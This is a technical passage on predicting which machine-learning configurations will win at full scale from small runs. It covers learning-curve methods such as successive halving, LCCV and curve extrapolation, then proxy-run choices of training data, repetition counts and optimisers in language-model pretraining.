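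Krueger and colleagues also answer the objection by simulating what happens if the safety zone is too short. Their simulated configurations come out top with a low probability at first and then, after a change point, at every step. The table gives the exact chance of dropping such a configuration, calculated from the rejection line for the default α and β, when it comes out top either half the time or a tenth of the time before the change.

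| Change comes after | 10 steps, top half the time | 10 steps, top a tenth of the time | 20 steps, top half the time | 20 steps, top a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 13% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 13% | 73% | 0.4% | 43% |
| 50% | 22% | 93% | 1% | 74% |
| 60% | 36% | 98% | 2% | 89% |

A safety zone that is slightly too short does little harm to a configuration that is already competitive about half the time. But a configuration whose learning curve starts well above the others will be a flop at nearly every early step, so the columns for a tenth of the time describe it better. With ten steps, CVST would usually drop such a configuration if the change came just one step too late. The simulations therefore only partly address the objection, because in them CVST is least tolerant of a late change in the configurations that most need the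 safety zone.

Using 20 steps lowers the risk in every row except the first, where it is already zero, and extends the guaranteed part from 20% of the data to 35%. It also increases the time each configuration spends in the zone, from 0.9% to 9.8% of a full training if training time is cubic, and from 30% to 140% if it is linear. The longer zone adds little time for slow kernel methods, but for learners with linear training time, the zone alone takes longer than training every configuration once on all the data.

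Buczak and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the training size roughly constant throughout their sequential test. Their method repeats the evaluation on different random resamples of the data and drops a configuration once it is clearly worse than the best one so far. It tests the logarithms of the errors instead of top and flop marks. In their experiments, it found settings about as good as those from ordinary random search with noticeably fewer evaluations. Since the training size doesn't grow, no crossing can occur during the test, and the method needs no safety zone. But each evaluation takes nearly as much computation as training on the full data, so the method can save computation only by reducing the number of repetitions.

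## Bounding or predicting the rest of a learning curve

Successive halving and CVST compare configurations by their errors at small training sizes, not by how fast those errors are falling. At 300 examples, the error of configuration B from the running example is 0.073 higher than A's, but it has fallen by 0.169 since 100 examples, while A's has fallen by only 0.042. A method that uses these slopes can keep B without a safety zone, either by calculating the lowest error B could still reach or by predicting the error it will reach.

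### The lowest error a convex curve can reach

Learning-curve cross-validation (LCCV), a method by Mohr and van Rijn, assumes that every learning curve is convex, so that it never falls faster later than it did earlier. Suppose that a configuration has errors e₁ and e₂ at its last two anchors, s₁ and s₂. Beyond s₂ its error can't fall faster than it did on average between the two anchors, so

e(N) ≥ e₂ − (N − s₂)·(e₁ − e₂)/(s₂ − s₁).

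The right-hand side extends the straight line through the last two anchors to the full size N. With N = 8,100, it gives these bounds for A and B.

| Last two anchors | Lowest possible error of A | Lowest possible error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 300 | −1.39 | −6.26 |
| 300 and 900 | −0.06 | −0.94 |
| 900 and 2,700 | 0.177 | 0.008 |
| Actual error at 8,100 | 0.211 | 0.144 |

LCCV evaluates configurations one after another and keeps track of the lowest full-size error so far. It trains each new configuration on larger and larger subsamples, and drops it as soon as its bound is above that error. If B comes first, the lowest error is 0.144. A's bound exceeds this at 2,700 examples, so LCCV drops A without training it on the full data. If A comes first, the lowest error is 0.211. B's bound stays below this, so LCCV trains B on the full data and selects it.

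With convex curves and exact errors, LCCV, unlike successive halving, never drops the best configuration, however small the first anchor is.

This safety takes a lot of computation because the bound is loose. An error rate can't be negative, so A's first two bounds give no information, and A has to train on 4,000 examples in total before LCCV can drop it. That is half the computation of a full training if training time is linear in the number of examples. With B and 80 configurations like A, LCCV would need the equivalent of about 40 full trainings, compared with five for the earlier successive-halving run on 81 configurations. If training time is quadratic, the figures are 11 and 1.5.

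LCCV drops configurations with flat, high error curves sooner. A configuration with errors of 0.460 at 100 examples and 0.455 at 300 can't get below 0.260 at 8,100, so LCCV can drop it after those two small training runs.

### Noise in the bound

Anchors that lie closer together give a tighter bound. With anchors at 1,350 and 2,700 examples, A's bound is 0.187 instead of 0.177, and it rises toward 0.200 as the first anchor approaches 2,700. But closer anchors also amplify any inaccuracy in the measured drop, because the formula multiplies it by (N − s₂)/(s₂ − s₁). That factor is 3 for anchors at 900 and 2,700, and 54 for anchors at 2,600 and 2,700.

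LCCV therefore repeats the training at each anchor and computes a confidence interval for the error. It draws a line from the top of the earlier interval to the bottom of the later one, which gives the most optimistic curve consistent with the intervals. If both of A's intervals are ±0.01, the bound falls from 0.177 to 0.107, and LCCV keeps A. To drop A at 2,700 examples, LCCV would need intervals of about ±0.0046, which require roughly 31,000 independent test predictions at each anchor. Repeated splits of 8,100 examples can supply that many predictions, but the predictions aren't independent because the splits reuse the same examples.

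After three anchors, LCCV also fits a power law to a configuration's errors. If the fit predicts a full-size error at least as low as the best so far, LCCV skips the remaining anchors and trains on the full data. When A is evaluated before B, B's errors at 100, 300 and 900 examples are enough to trigger this skip. A wrong prediction wastes one full training run but can't eliminate a good configuration.

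In the worst case, LCCV neither drops a configuration nor skips ahead. If each anchor is twice the previous one and training time grows at least linearly with training size, the smaller runs together take less time than the last one, so LCCV takes at most twice as long as ordinary cross-validation.

### What a non-convex curve does to the bound

The bound fails if a curve falls more steeply later than before. In the earlier example of a phase transition, least squares had an error of almost exactly 50% up to 99 examples and zero from 100 onwards. A line through its errors at 60 and 80 examples is flat, so the bound is 50% at every larger size. LCCV would drop least squares in favour of a learner with an error of 30%.

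A peak in the learning curve can also make the bound wrong. Least squares with 1,000 features had an excess error of 0.19 at 900 examples and 1.00 at 990. A convex curve that has started to rise can't come down again, so the bound for least squares at 10,000 examples is far above 0.25, the steady excess error of the competing learner. The actual excess error of least squares at 10,000 examples is 0.001.

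LCCV checks whether the measured errors fit some convex curve. If they don't, it goes back one anchor and measures again. This corrects violations caused by noise, but neither of these examples would fail the check in time, because the flat stretch and a fall followed by a rise are both consistent with a convex curve. The errors violate convexity only once they later drop, and by then LCCV has discarded the learner.

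Yan and colleagues found significant violations of convexity in 10.3% of curves on their curated datasets. How much harm these violations do depends on whether the affected learners would have won. In an early round of experiments with LCCV, 92% of the curves were convex at every anchor, and none of the strongly non-convex ones was close to competitive. It is not safe to rely on this pattern, since TabNet was competitive on larger datasets despite its phase transitions.

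Mohr and van Rijn tested LCCV on 75 datasets. In over 90% of cases it matched the performance of five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation, and the difference was never more than 2.5%. It reduced running time by a median of over 50%. This saving is modest compared with those of successive halving or CVST, as expected, because LCCV drops a configuration only when it seems unable to win.

In the early experiments, on 67 datasets, each search tried 200 random combinations of classifier and preprocessing, with a limit of five minutes per candidate. On two datasets, LCCV took at least an hour longer than five-fold cross-validation and chose clearly worse models, because it trained good candidates at one anchor after another until they ran out of time. When there is a time limit, a bound too loose to support a decision can therefore lead to a worse model as well as a longer search, even if the learning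 curves are convex.

### Fitting a formula to the curve

A prediction can settle a comparison earlier than a bound, because it estimates where the curve will end instead of allowing for the best case. The usual formula is the power law

e(n) = a + b·n^(−c),

in which a is the final level and c sets how fast the error approaches it. Three anchors are enough to find the three constants. Suppose that each anchor is three times the previous one, as with 100, 300 and 900 examples. Let d₁ be the drop in error from the first anchor to the second, and d₂ the drop from the second to the third. Under a power law, every further tripling shrinks the drop by the same factor, ρ = d₂/d₁. Two more triplings lead from 900 to 8,100, so

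predicted e(8,100) = e(900) − d₂·(ρ + ρ²).

For B, the drops are 0.169 and 0.098, which gives ρ = 0.577 and a prediction of 0.144. For A, the prediction is 0.211. Both predictions are exact because the curves are power laws and the errors contain no noise. A and B tied at 900 examples, and the extrapolation correctly ranks B ahead.

A little noise is enough to make these predictions unreliable. The table shows the predictions when the measured error at 300 training examples is off by 0.01, which is about one standard error with 1,800 test examples.

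| Error measured at 300 examples | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.211 | 0.144 |
| 0.01 too high | 0.158 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 too low | 0.228 | 0.169 |

If A's measured error is too high and B's is too low, the predictions are 0.158 for A and 0.169 for B, so A is predicted to do better. The overestimate helps A because its curve then seems to fall faster after 300 examples. In that case ρ is slightly above 1, so the drops grow, and no power law that levels off fits the data.

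*Predicting sample size required for classification performance* reports that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted inverse power laws to gene-activity datasets with 53 to 280 examples, and that their predicted error rates were off by 1% to 7%. That is not accurate enough to choose between configurations that differ by one or two points.

More flexible formulas do better. Mohr and colleagues compared many of them on the curves in LCDB 1.0 and found that formulas with four constants could extrapolate significantly better than the usual power laws, exponentials and logarithms with two or three. The best overall was mmf4,

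e(n) = (a·b + c·n^d)/(b + n^d),

which starts at a, ends at c, and is halfway between them where n^d = b. They advise caution about the result because they had various problems with the fitting.

No formula of this type can follow a peak or a dip. Yan and colleagues fitted three formulas with four constants to the newer database. With the power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones, and also more than ten times as large for non-convex curves as for convex ones. The other two formulas gave similar results. These errors were measured on the points used in the fit, so the curves were hard to describe even without extrapolation.

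Predicting the lowest error in a pool of learners adds a bias, because the lowest of several noisy predictions is often one that noise has pushed down. In the early LCCV experiments, power laws fitted to the curves of 17 learners predicted how much the lowest error in the pool would improve if the data doubled. The predictions were within 0.025 of the true value in only about half of the cases and were often too optimistic, as expected from this bias.

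### Predictions with a probability attached

Bayesian methods predict a probability distribution for the final error instead of a single value, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. They start from a prior, which describes how likely each possible curve is before any measurement, and update it with the observed part of the curve. A simple stopping rule is to drop a configuration when its chance of beating the best error so far falls below a threshold such as 5%.

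Suppose the distribution for A at 8,100 examples is normal with a mean of 0.211 and a standard deviation of 0.03. A's chance of beating B's 0.144 is then 1.3%, so the rule drops A. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance is 9.1%, and the rule keeps A. The decision depends on the standard deviation as much as on the mean, so if a model underestimates the standard deviation, the rule drops too many configurations.

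Mohr and van Rijn's survey of learning curves distinguishes two sources of width in the predicted range. One is noise from random data splits and random elements in the learner, and the other is the model's uncertainty about the true curve. Repeating the runs averages out the noise, but this doesn't help if the prior gives the true shape of the curve almost no probability.

*Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) reviews the main Bayesian methods. Domhan and co-authors combined several formulas into a weighted mixture, with a prior that favours curves that improve and then level off. They applied it to neural network training curves, using performance over the first epochs of a run as input. Such a prior suits an ordinary training curve but disadvantages a configuration that stays flat for a long time before improving. Klein and co-authors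 later used a neural network to set the mixture weights, which lets the method learn from the curves of other configurations.

Updating a mixture like this for every curve takes a lot of computation. LC-PFN avoids this by using a network trained in advance on millions of artificial curves drawn from such a prior. The network takes the observed part of a curve and returns the distribution for the rest in a single pass. In tests on training curves from 53 datasets, a stopping rule based on its predictions made model selection two to six times as fast on 45 of the datasets, and the predictions added almost no computation.

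A later version was trained on real learning curves, with the number of training examples on the horizontal axis, and predicted such curves better than earlier versions did. On curves from LCDB 1.0, the approach was strongest when given only a small part of the curve. It was sometimes badly overconfident, more often when given more of the curve. It also did consistently poorly on support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel. Their curves are often ill-behaved, which probably explains at least some of these failures.

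### Sharing information between configurations

The methods above mostly extrapolate each curve separately. Fabolas (Klein et al., 2017) instead fits one model to all the runs so far. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts similar results for similar inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It takes the hyperparameter values and the data size as inputs, so it can predict a distribution for the error at any size, including the full one.

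Fabolas uses the model to choose which configuration to train next and on how many examples, rather than dropping configurations by a rule. It looks for the run that will give the most information about the best full-size configuration per unit of computing time, so many of its runs can use small training sets.

A model shared across configurations can protect late improvers in a way that separately fitted curves can't. If its data include a flexible configuration whose curve falls steeply between a small and a large subsample, it can predict a similar fall for neighbouring configurations that have trained only on small ones. This requires that at least one flexible configuration has already trained on a larger subsample, and that configurations with similar hyperparameters behave alike.

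Curves from a single learner suit this approach. In *Building an experimental learning curve database*, das Neves Brito (2025) trained 1,000 random configurations of gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, on each of ten datasets. The configurations varied in six hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the depth and number of trees. A gradient-boosting model then predicted the whole learning curve of a new configuration from its hyperparameters alone, and did so better than a random forest or ridge regression.

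### Extrapolation compared with picking the current leader

A much simpler alternative to all these predictions is to assume that whichever configuration leads now will still lead at the full size. Kielhöfer compared this assumption with two kinds of extrapolation for predicting which of two learners would be more accurate at 4,096 examples, using the curves of 20 learners on 248 datasets in LCDB 1.0. One method fitted mmf4 to the observed part of each curve. The other found the four datasets on which the same learner's curve had been most similar so far, after rescaling, and averaged the learner's results on those datasets at the target size.

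The table gives the share of wrong choices, calculated from Kielhöfer's counts for 28,460 pairs of curves. The formula needs at least two anchors, so it has no entry in the first row.

| Largest training size seen | Current leader | Fitted formula | Curves from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.2% | | 26.2% |
| 91 | 23.4% | 27.1% | 20.8% |
| 362 | 15.2% | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| 2,896 | 4.2% | 5.3% | 6.9% |

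The fitted formula did worse than picking the leader at every size shown. Curves from other datasets helped at small sizes but had lost their advantage by the time the size reached 362 examples. As a rough guide, Kielhöfer recommends using them when the largest anchor is less than a fifth to a tenth of the target size.

Extrapolation changes the choice only when it predicts that the two curves will cross. It reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of those predicted crossings are real. At 91 examples, 41% of the crossings predicted by the formula were real, compared with 57% of those predicted from other datasets. At 362 examples, the figures were 43% and 48%. The formula also missed most of the real crossings, and at 91 examples it found 37% of them.

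Kielhöfer also measured the average loss in accuracy. When only small training sizes were available, the method based on other datasets was wrong in more than 20% of cases, but the average loss was under 1.5 percentage points. The formula did no better than picking the current leader by this measure either.

When predicting the accuracy itself, however, the formula beat the assumption that accuracy would stay at its last value. A likely reason is that most learners improve with more data, so assuming no improvement underestimates both learners in a pair, but much of that error cancels when the two are compared. To change the ranking correctly, a method has to predict the difference between the two learners' improvements, which is smaller and noisier than the improvements themselves.

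Kielhöfer repeated the analysis on HIGGS, a large dataset of simulated particle collisions, and got broadly the same result. All the learners had default settings. The main results stop at 4,096 examples, so they don't cover crossings as late as the one on the Patent dataset, and they include many pairs in which neither learner is a serious candidate. The formula's poor results are weaker evidence against LCCV, which drops a configuration only when it would be uncompetitive even under an optimistic linear extrapolation.

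Newer evidence on configurations of a single learner also shows that the method that predicts performance most accurately may not rank configurations best. In das Neves Brito's gradient-boosting data, mmf4 predicted performance most accurately, but a random forest ranked the configurations better than mmf4 or the baseline. The comparison covers ten datasets and has no significance tests, so it is weak evidence for random forests in particular. For training curves, Egele and colleagues' finding that a fixed early cut did well against two extrapolation methods also supports the distinction between predicting performance and ranking configurations.

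## Choosing data and methods for large language models from small runs

Developers of large language models often choose training text and an optimiser by comparing candidates in small proxy runs. A proxy run usually uses both a smaller model and fewer training tokens than the final run. If the ranking reverses at full size, the cause may be the larger model, the larger dataset, or settings that suited only one of the two scales.

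Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give the usual formula for the loss of a model with P parameters trained on D tokens, known as the Chinchilla law:

loss(P, D) = E + a/P^α + b/D^β.

The second term falls as the model grows, like an approximation error, and the third falls as the data grows, like an estimation error. Either term can reverse the ranking of two candidates with different constants. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, both terms shrink together, and nobody can tell which one caused a reversal. Separating their effects requires runs that vary P with D fixed, or D with P fixed.

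### Ranking 25 bodies of training text

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well proxy runs rank training data. The study used 25 corpora (bodies of training text), including well-known web collections and variants with different filtering or mixing. On each corpus, the researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter model read about 100 billion tokens and a 150-million-parameter model about 15 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller run used about 2% as much. Because model size and the amount of data shrank together, the study can't attribute a reversal in the rankings to either one alone.

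The target ranking came from the largest models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Rankings at 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora in the right order, and this share rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. According to Viola, who audited the same models, none of the 13 smaller sizes exceeded 89%. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of a 3.7-million-parameter model, trained on 87 million tokens, ordered the corpora no better than chance on two benchmarks.

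ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave a usable ranking of the corpora with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly informative until late in the target runs. A benchmark ranks corpora well when the differences between their scores are large compared with the variation between seeds. Even among the 1-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some corpora, so some of the wrongly ordered pairs probably reflect noise instead of crossings.

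A finer measure than accuracy can reduce this problem. Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from near chance to about 80%, although two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes, where accuracy tended to be the better predictor.

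Koh and colleagues instead scored small models on how well they predicted worked solutions written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. Proxies with fewer than 100 million parameters then ordered 80.8% of the pairs correctly. Matching that accuracy with the best of five other measures took at least 100 times as much compute. The 80.8% figure covers only two benchmarks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 80% above.

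Reasoning tests are harder to use at small scale. Koh and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was noisy and tended to fall as its training data grew, while larger models improved steadily. They report that developers therefore sometimes use proxy models with up to 15 billion parameters to compare reasoning ability.

### Why scaling laws did no better than one small size

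Ranking at a single size can't anticipate a crossing between that size and the target. Extrapolation can, at least in principle, so Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight scaling-law methods. The standard version fitted two curves for each corpus, using at least three model sizes:

loss = A/C^α + E  
accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b.

The first curve predicts loss from training compute, and the second converts loss into benchmark accuracy. The method then chooses the corpus with the highest predicted accuracy at the target size. Other versions fitted fewer constants, left out early checkpoints or went directly from compute to accuracy. At best, the eight methods did as well as single-size ranking with the same compute.

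A likely reason for this is that the difference between two candidates' improvements is hard to predict, as it was for ordinary learning curves. Each fit also used only one random seed. The compute used by the extra models doesn't explain the result. Compute grows with the square of model size in this collection, so adding models of half and a quarter the size increases the total by only 31%.

Ranking at a single size worked well, so Magnusson and colleagues infer that relatively few crossings occur. However, the measured trends crossed often, and they found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. The collection has only one ratio of tokens to parameters, so they used a formula based on compute alone. Methods that estimate the effects of model size and data separately might do better.

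### What an 89% score can hide

Viola's November 2026 audit used these models for the earlier example, in which a ranking that puts the worst corpus first still has 92% of the pairs in the right order. All the smaller sizes scored below 92%, so none of their scores alone can rule out choosing the worst corpus.

The actual choices were better than that. Still, the top-ranked corpus came within one point of the best at only 4 of the 13 smaller sizes. A high correlation gives little more assurance. Across all corpora and benchmarks, the accuracies of the 530-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.977 with those of the largest models. Even with that correlation, someone choosing a separate corpus for each benchmark could lose an average of 12.1 points, the largest loss possible.

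The audit treats the largest models' accuracies as exact, although they vary between seeds. A regret of a few tenths of a point may therefore be due to that variation.

### A learning rate that changes which corpus wins

The ranking of two corpora can reverse even when model size and data size stay the same. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* demonstrates this with DCLM, a widely used web corpus, and a variant with stricter removal of repeated text. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on each, using two similar learning rates that practitioners might choose. DCLM gave lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy at the lower rate, but the variant did better on both at the higher rate.

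Data teams usually train on every corpus with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but the team that trains the final model will tune its settings to the chosen corpus. The paper therefore argues that the goal should be to find the corpus that gives the lowest loss when the settings are tuned to it, and it criticises *DataDecide* for using fixed settings at the target size.

Tuning every proxy would take many runs, so the proposed shortcut is to train them all at a very low learning rate, typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001 instead of the usual 0.0003. The researchers tested this on 23 data recipes, using 125-million-parameter proxies and 1-billion-parameter target models, with the targets tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between proxies and targets rose above 0.95. In a test with three kinds of proxy, standard learning rates gave correlations below 0.75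 and could lead to choosing a corpus with a loss more than 0.25 higher than that of the best one. Most of these runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so model size and data size again grew together.

The explanation considers a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the validation loss and H the matrix of the validation loss's curvatures. A step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by approximately

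−η·(g_val · g) + ½η²·(gᵀHg).

The first term measures how well the training data steers the model towards lower validation loss. The second penalizes overshooting. When η is tiny, η² is far smaller, so the first term determines the ranking.

Suppose corpus 1 has an alignment g_val · g of 1 and a curvature gᵀHg of 6, while corpus 2 has an alignment of 0.9 and a curvature of 2. The table shows the fall in validation loss.

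| Learning rate | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0097 | 0.0089 |
| 0.05 | 0.0425 | 0.0425 |
| 0.10 | 0.0700 | 0.0800 |
| Best for each corpus | 0.083 | 0.203 |

The order reverses at a learning rate of 0.05, as the argument predicts. But the last row shows that comparing corpora at a tiny learning rate can also favor the wrong one. When the rate is tuned for each corpus, the largest fall in loss is the squared alignment divided by twice the curvature, so curvature matters again and corpus 2 does much better. The one-step argument explains why the ranking is stable at low rates, but it doesn't show that tuning would produce the same ranking.

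The paper bases this on its experiments and on a theorem about random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network. If such a model is wide enough and its learning rate is small enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would. The theorem doesn't cover real language models, which also change their internal features during training.

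The experiments are also limited to models of up to 1 billion parameters and to training without repeated data. Ten of the 23 recipes were mixtures of text from the Pile, the collection that also supplied the validation text. Training at a low learning rate favors recipes whose text resembles the validation text, so this test may have suited the method unusually well.

### Repeated data favours smaller counts in larger models

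When good text is scarce, developers also have to choose how many times to repeat it. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, compared repetition counts for a fixed target corpus of 100 million tokens. The training text was 80% target corpus and 20% general web text, so a run with r repetitions had 125 million × r tokens at every model size. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule. Only model size changed between scales, so it must have caused the reversals in ranking.

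On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24. With 80 million parameters, loss was instead lower with 24 repetitions, by 0.139 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). The larger model trained with 36 repetitions therefore gave the correct next token a probability about 13% lower, on a geometric average. The table shows the extra loss from keeping a repetition count at a larger size because it looked better at a smaller one.

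| Target corpus | Model sizes | Best count tested at larger size | Extra loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-derived | 35M to 80M | 24 | 0.139 |
| Proof-Pile-2 (mathematics) | 50M to 80M | 8 | 0.104 |
| PubMed (medicine) | 80M to 520M | 8 | 0.854 |
| Caselaw (court decisions) | 80M to 520M | 12 | 2.492 |

Wang and Kanamori also compared 8 and 16 repetitions of Proof-Pile-2 at 520 million parameters, in two experiments with six seeds each. Eight repetitions did better with every seed, a result too consistent to be noise. The average gap was about half a nat, and eight repetitions needed half as many training tokens.

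Their simplest model of the loss contains one term that falls with more training and one that rises as the network overfits the repeated text:

loss = A_P + B/√r + K·P·r.

The first term depends only on model size P. In the last term, the harm from each repetition is proportional to P. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives a best number of repetitions proportional to P^(−2/3), so going from 35 million to 80 million parameters should reduce it by 42%. On the Wikipedia text, the best measured number fell from 48 to 24, though the 80-million-parameter experiment did not include 48. The formula was less accurate over a wider range of model sizes. For Proof-Pile-2 at 520 million parameters, it gave 4 repetitions instead of 8.

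Wang and Kanamori therefore keep three candidates instead of trusting one prediction. For each count, they measure how far its loss exceeds the lowest loss at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, fit a straight line to this excess against the logarithm of model size, and extend the line to the target size. They shortlist the three counts with the lowest predicted excess. On PubMed and Caselaw, these shortlists included the best of seven counts at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Keeping the best three at 80 million would have missed the best count at 520 million on both corpora, with regrets of 0.213 and 0.658 nats. A shortlist gives little protection if all its members are wrong in the same direction.

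Extrapolation helped here even though it hadn't helped rank the 25 corpora. A likely reason is that repetition counts have a natural order and the best count falls steadily as models grow, whereas corpora have no such order.

Whether the best repetition count rises or falls with model size depends on the training budget. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study in which it rose mildly. That study kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, so larger models also trained for longer in total.

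### Does Muon's advantage shrink in larger models?

AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and Soap treat each weight matrix as a whole. Wen and colleagues measured the speed-up from a newer optimiser as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the newer optimiser needs. The best speed-up fell from 1.4 at 130 million parameters to about 1.3 at 300 to 520 million and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion.

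One optimiser study varied model size and tokens per parameter separately, so their effects can be told apart. The speed-up of matrix-based optimisers such as Muon over AdamW fell with model size but rose with the amount of data. A proxy run that shrinks both could therefore overstate or understate the final advantage. At 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, Muon's lower loss no longer brought better benchmark results, with an average accuracy of 67.0% against 67.2% for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but that model is nearly six times larger than any trained in the study.

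Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the shrinking advantage comes from poor settings in the larger models. They adjusted the learning rate with the μP rule, which aims to keep each step's effect on a layer's output constant as layers get wider. They also made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, then kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speed-up quickly vanished when these settings were scaled incorrectly.

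Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast as it was with a widely copied recipe, which accounts for many of the larger speed-ups that other papers had claimed.

The evidence doesn't settle the question. Poorly scaled settings can't easily explain the first part of the decline, because Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser at each size up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, however, they extrapolated the settings and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. Slightly worse settings for Muon at that size would also make its advantage appear to shrink. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) supports Qiu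 and colleagues. It found nearly identical scaling exponents for the two optimisers, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute as Muon throughout the range tested.

Some small advantages grow as models get larger. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a variant of Muon that changes its weight decay during training. About 90% of the variant's apparent gain at small scale disappeared once ordinary Muon was tuned just as carefully. The remaining gain grew from about 10% to 21% of the apparent gain as the number of active parameters rose eightfold.

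Which configuration wins also depends on what happens after pretraining. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) once the pretraining dataset is large enough. Larger models need fewer tokens per parameter for this reversal to occur. Comparing pretraining losses would not reveal it.

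### Diffusion models and repeated text

An autoregressive language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, so its task changes with each pass over the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 25, 50 and 100 million distinct tokens, using models of up to 2.5 billion parameters and up to 800 passes over the data.

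After one pass over 100 million tokens, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. The order reversed after many passes. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes and then overfitted, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The number of distinct tokens was the same throughout, so the reversal came from more passes and changes in model size rather than extra data.

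"Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings" estimates that the compute at which diffusion models start to outperform autoregressive ones grows with the number of distinct tokens U as U^2.174. Twice as much distinct text therefore raises the required compute about 4.5-fold, and ten times as much raises it about 150-fold. A proxy run that repeats a small subsample until it matches the full run's token count can therefore favor diffusion, even if an autoregressive model would do better on the full text read once.

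However, unequal tuning probably explains most of diffusion's advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues first reproduced the advantage with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million distinct tokens. They then tuned the autoregressive model, which included using a much stronger weight decay, and gave the diffusion model the same weight decay.

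| Loss at 257 million parameters | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the remaining gap of 0.06 doesn't show that the autoregressive model is better. The two were also comparable at 140 and 664 million parameters. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise concludes that autoregressive models can match or exceed diffusion's data efficiency with weight decay and dropout.

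Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, reporting that adding noise to an autoregressive model's inputs or parameters helps but can't close the gap with diffusion models. In their experiments, diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones earlier when the models were larger and later when there was more distinct data. A 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook its autoregressive counterpart on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code, far more data than Xu and colleagues used. But Xu and colleagues report that Ni, Liu and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.1, so stronger regularisation might change that result as well.

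Random masking may still be useful, but a developer who tests it only on a small model might well drop it. Xu and colleagues added a second prediction task with masked inputs to well-regularised autoregressive models. With the same 100 million distinct tokens, this lowered the loss by only 0.006 at 72 million parameters but by about 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

### Safeguards in practice

According to Magnusson and colleagues, the developers of DCLM ranked candidate corpora at single small scales, while the Llama 3 team extrapolated from several. Developers rarely train rejected candidates at full size, so neither approach shows whether one would have done better.

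Comparing configurations at several scales shows whether a lead is growing or shrinking. The comparison is most informative if some runs change only the model size and others only the amount of data. Wen and colleagues compared optimisers this way, using four model sizes and up to five ratios of tokens to parameters. If the final run will repeat its data, the small runs should repeat theirs to the same degree.

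Tuning each candidate separately guards against rankings that only reflect which candidate the chosen settings suit best. *Tune the Baseline First* recommends tuning the baseline at every scale reported. If that takes too much compute, a tested scaling rule such as μP can supply the settings for larger models, and a few runs with learning rates near the predicted one can check them.

Training several finalists at the larger size guards against small errors at the top of the ranking from smaller runs. In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, doing the smaller runs and then training three finalists at 520 million parameters would have taken 65.6% less compute than training all seven candidates at that size.

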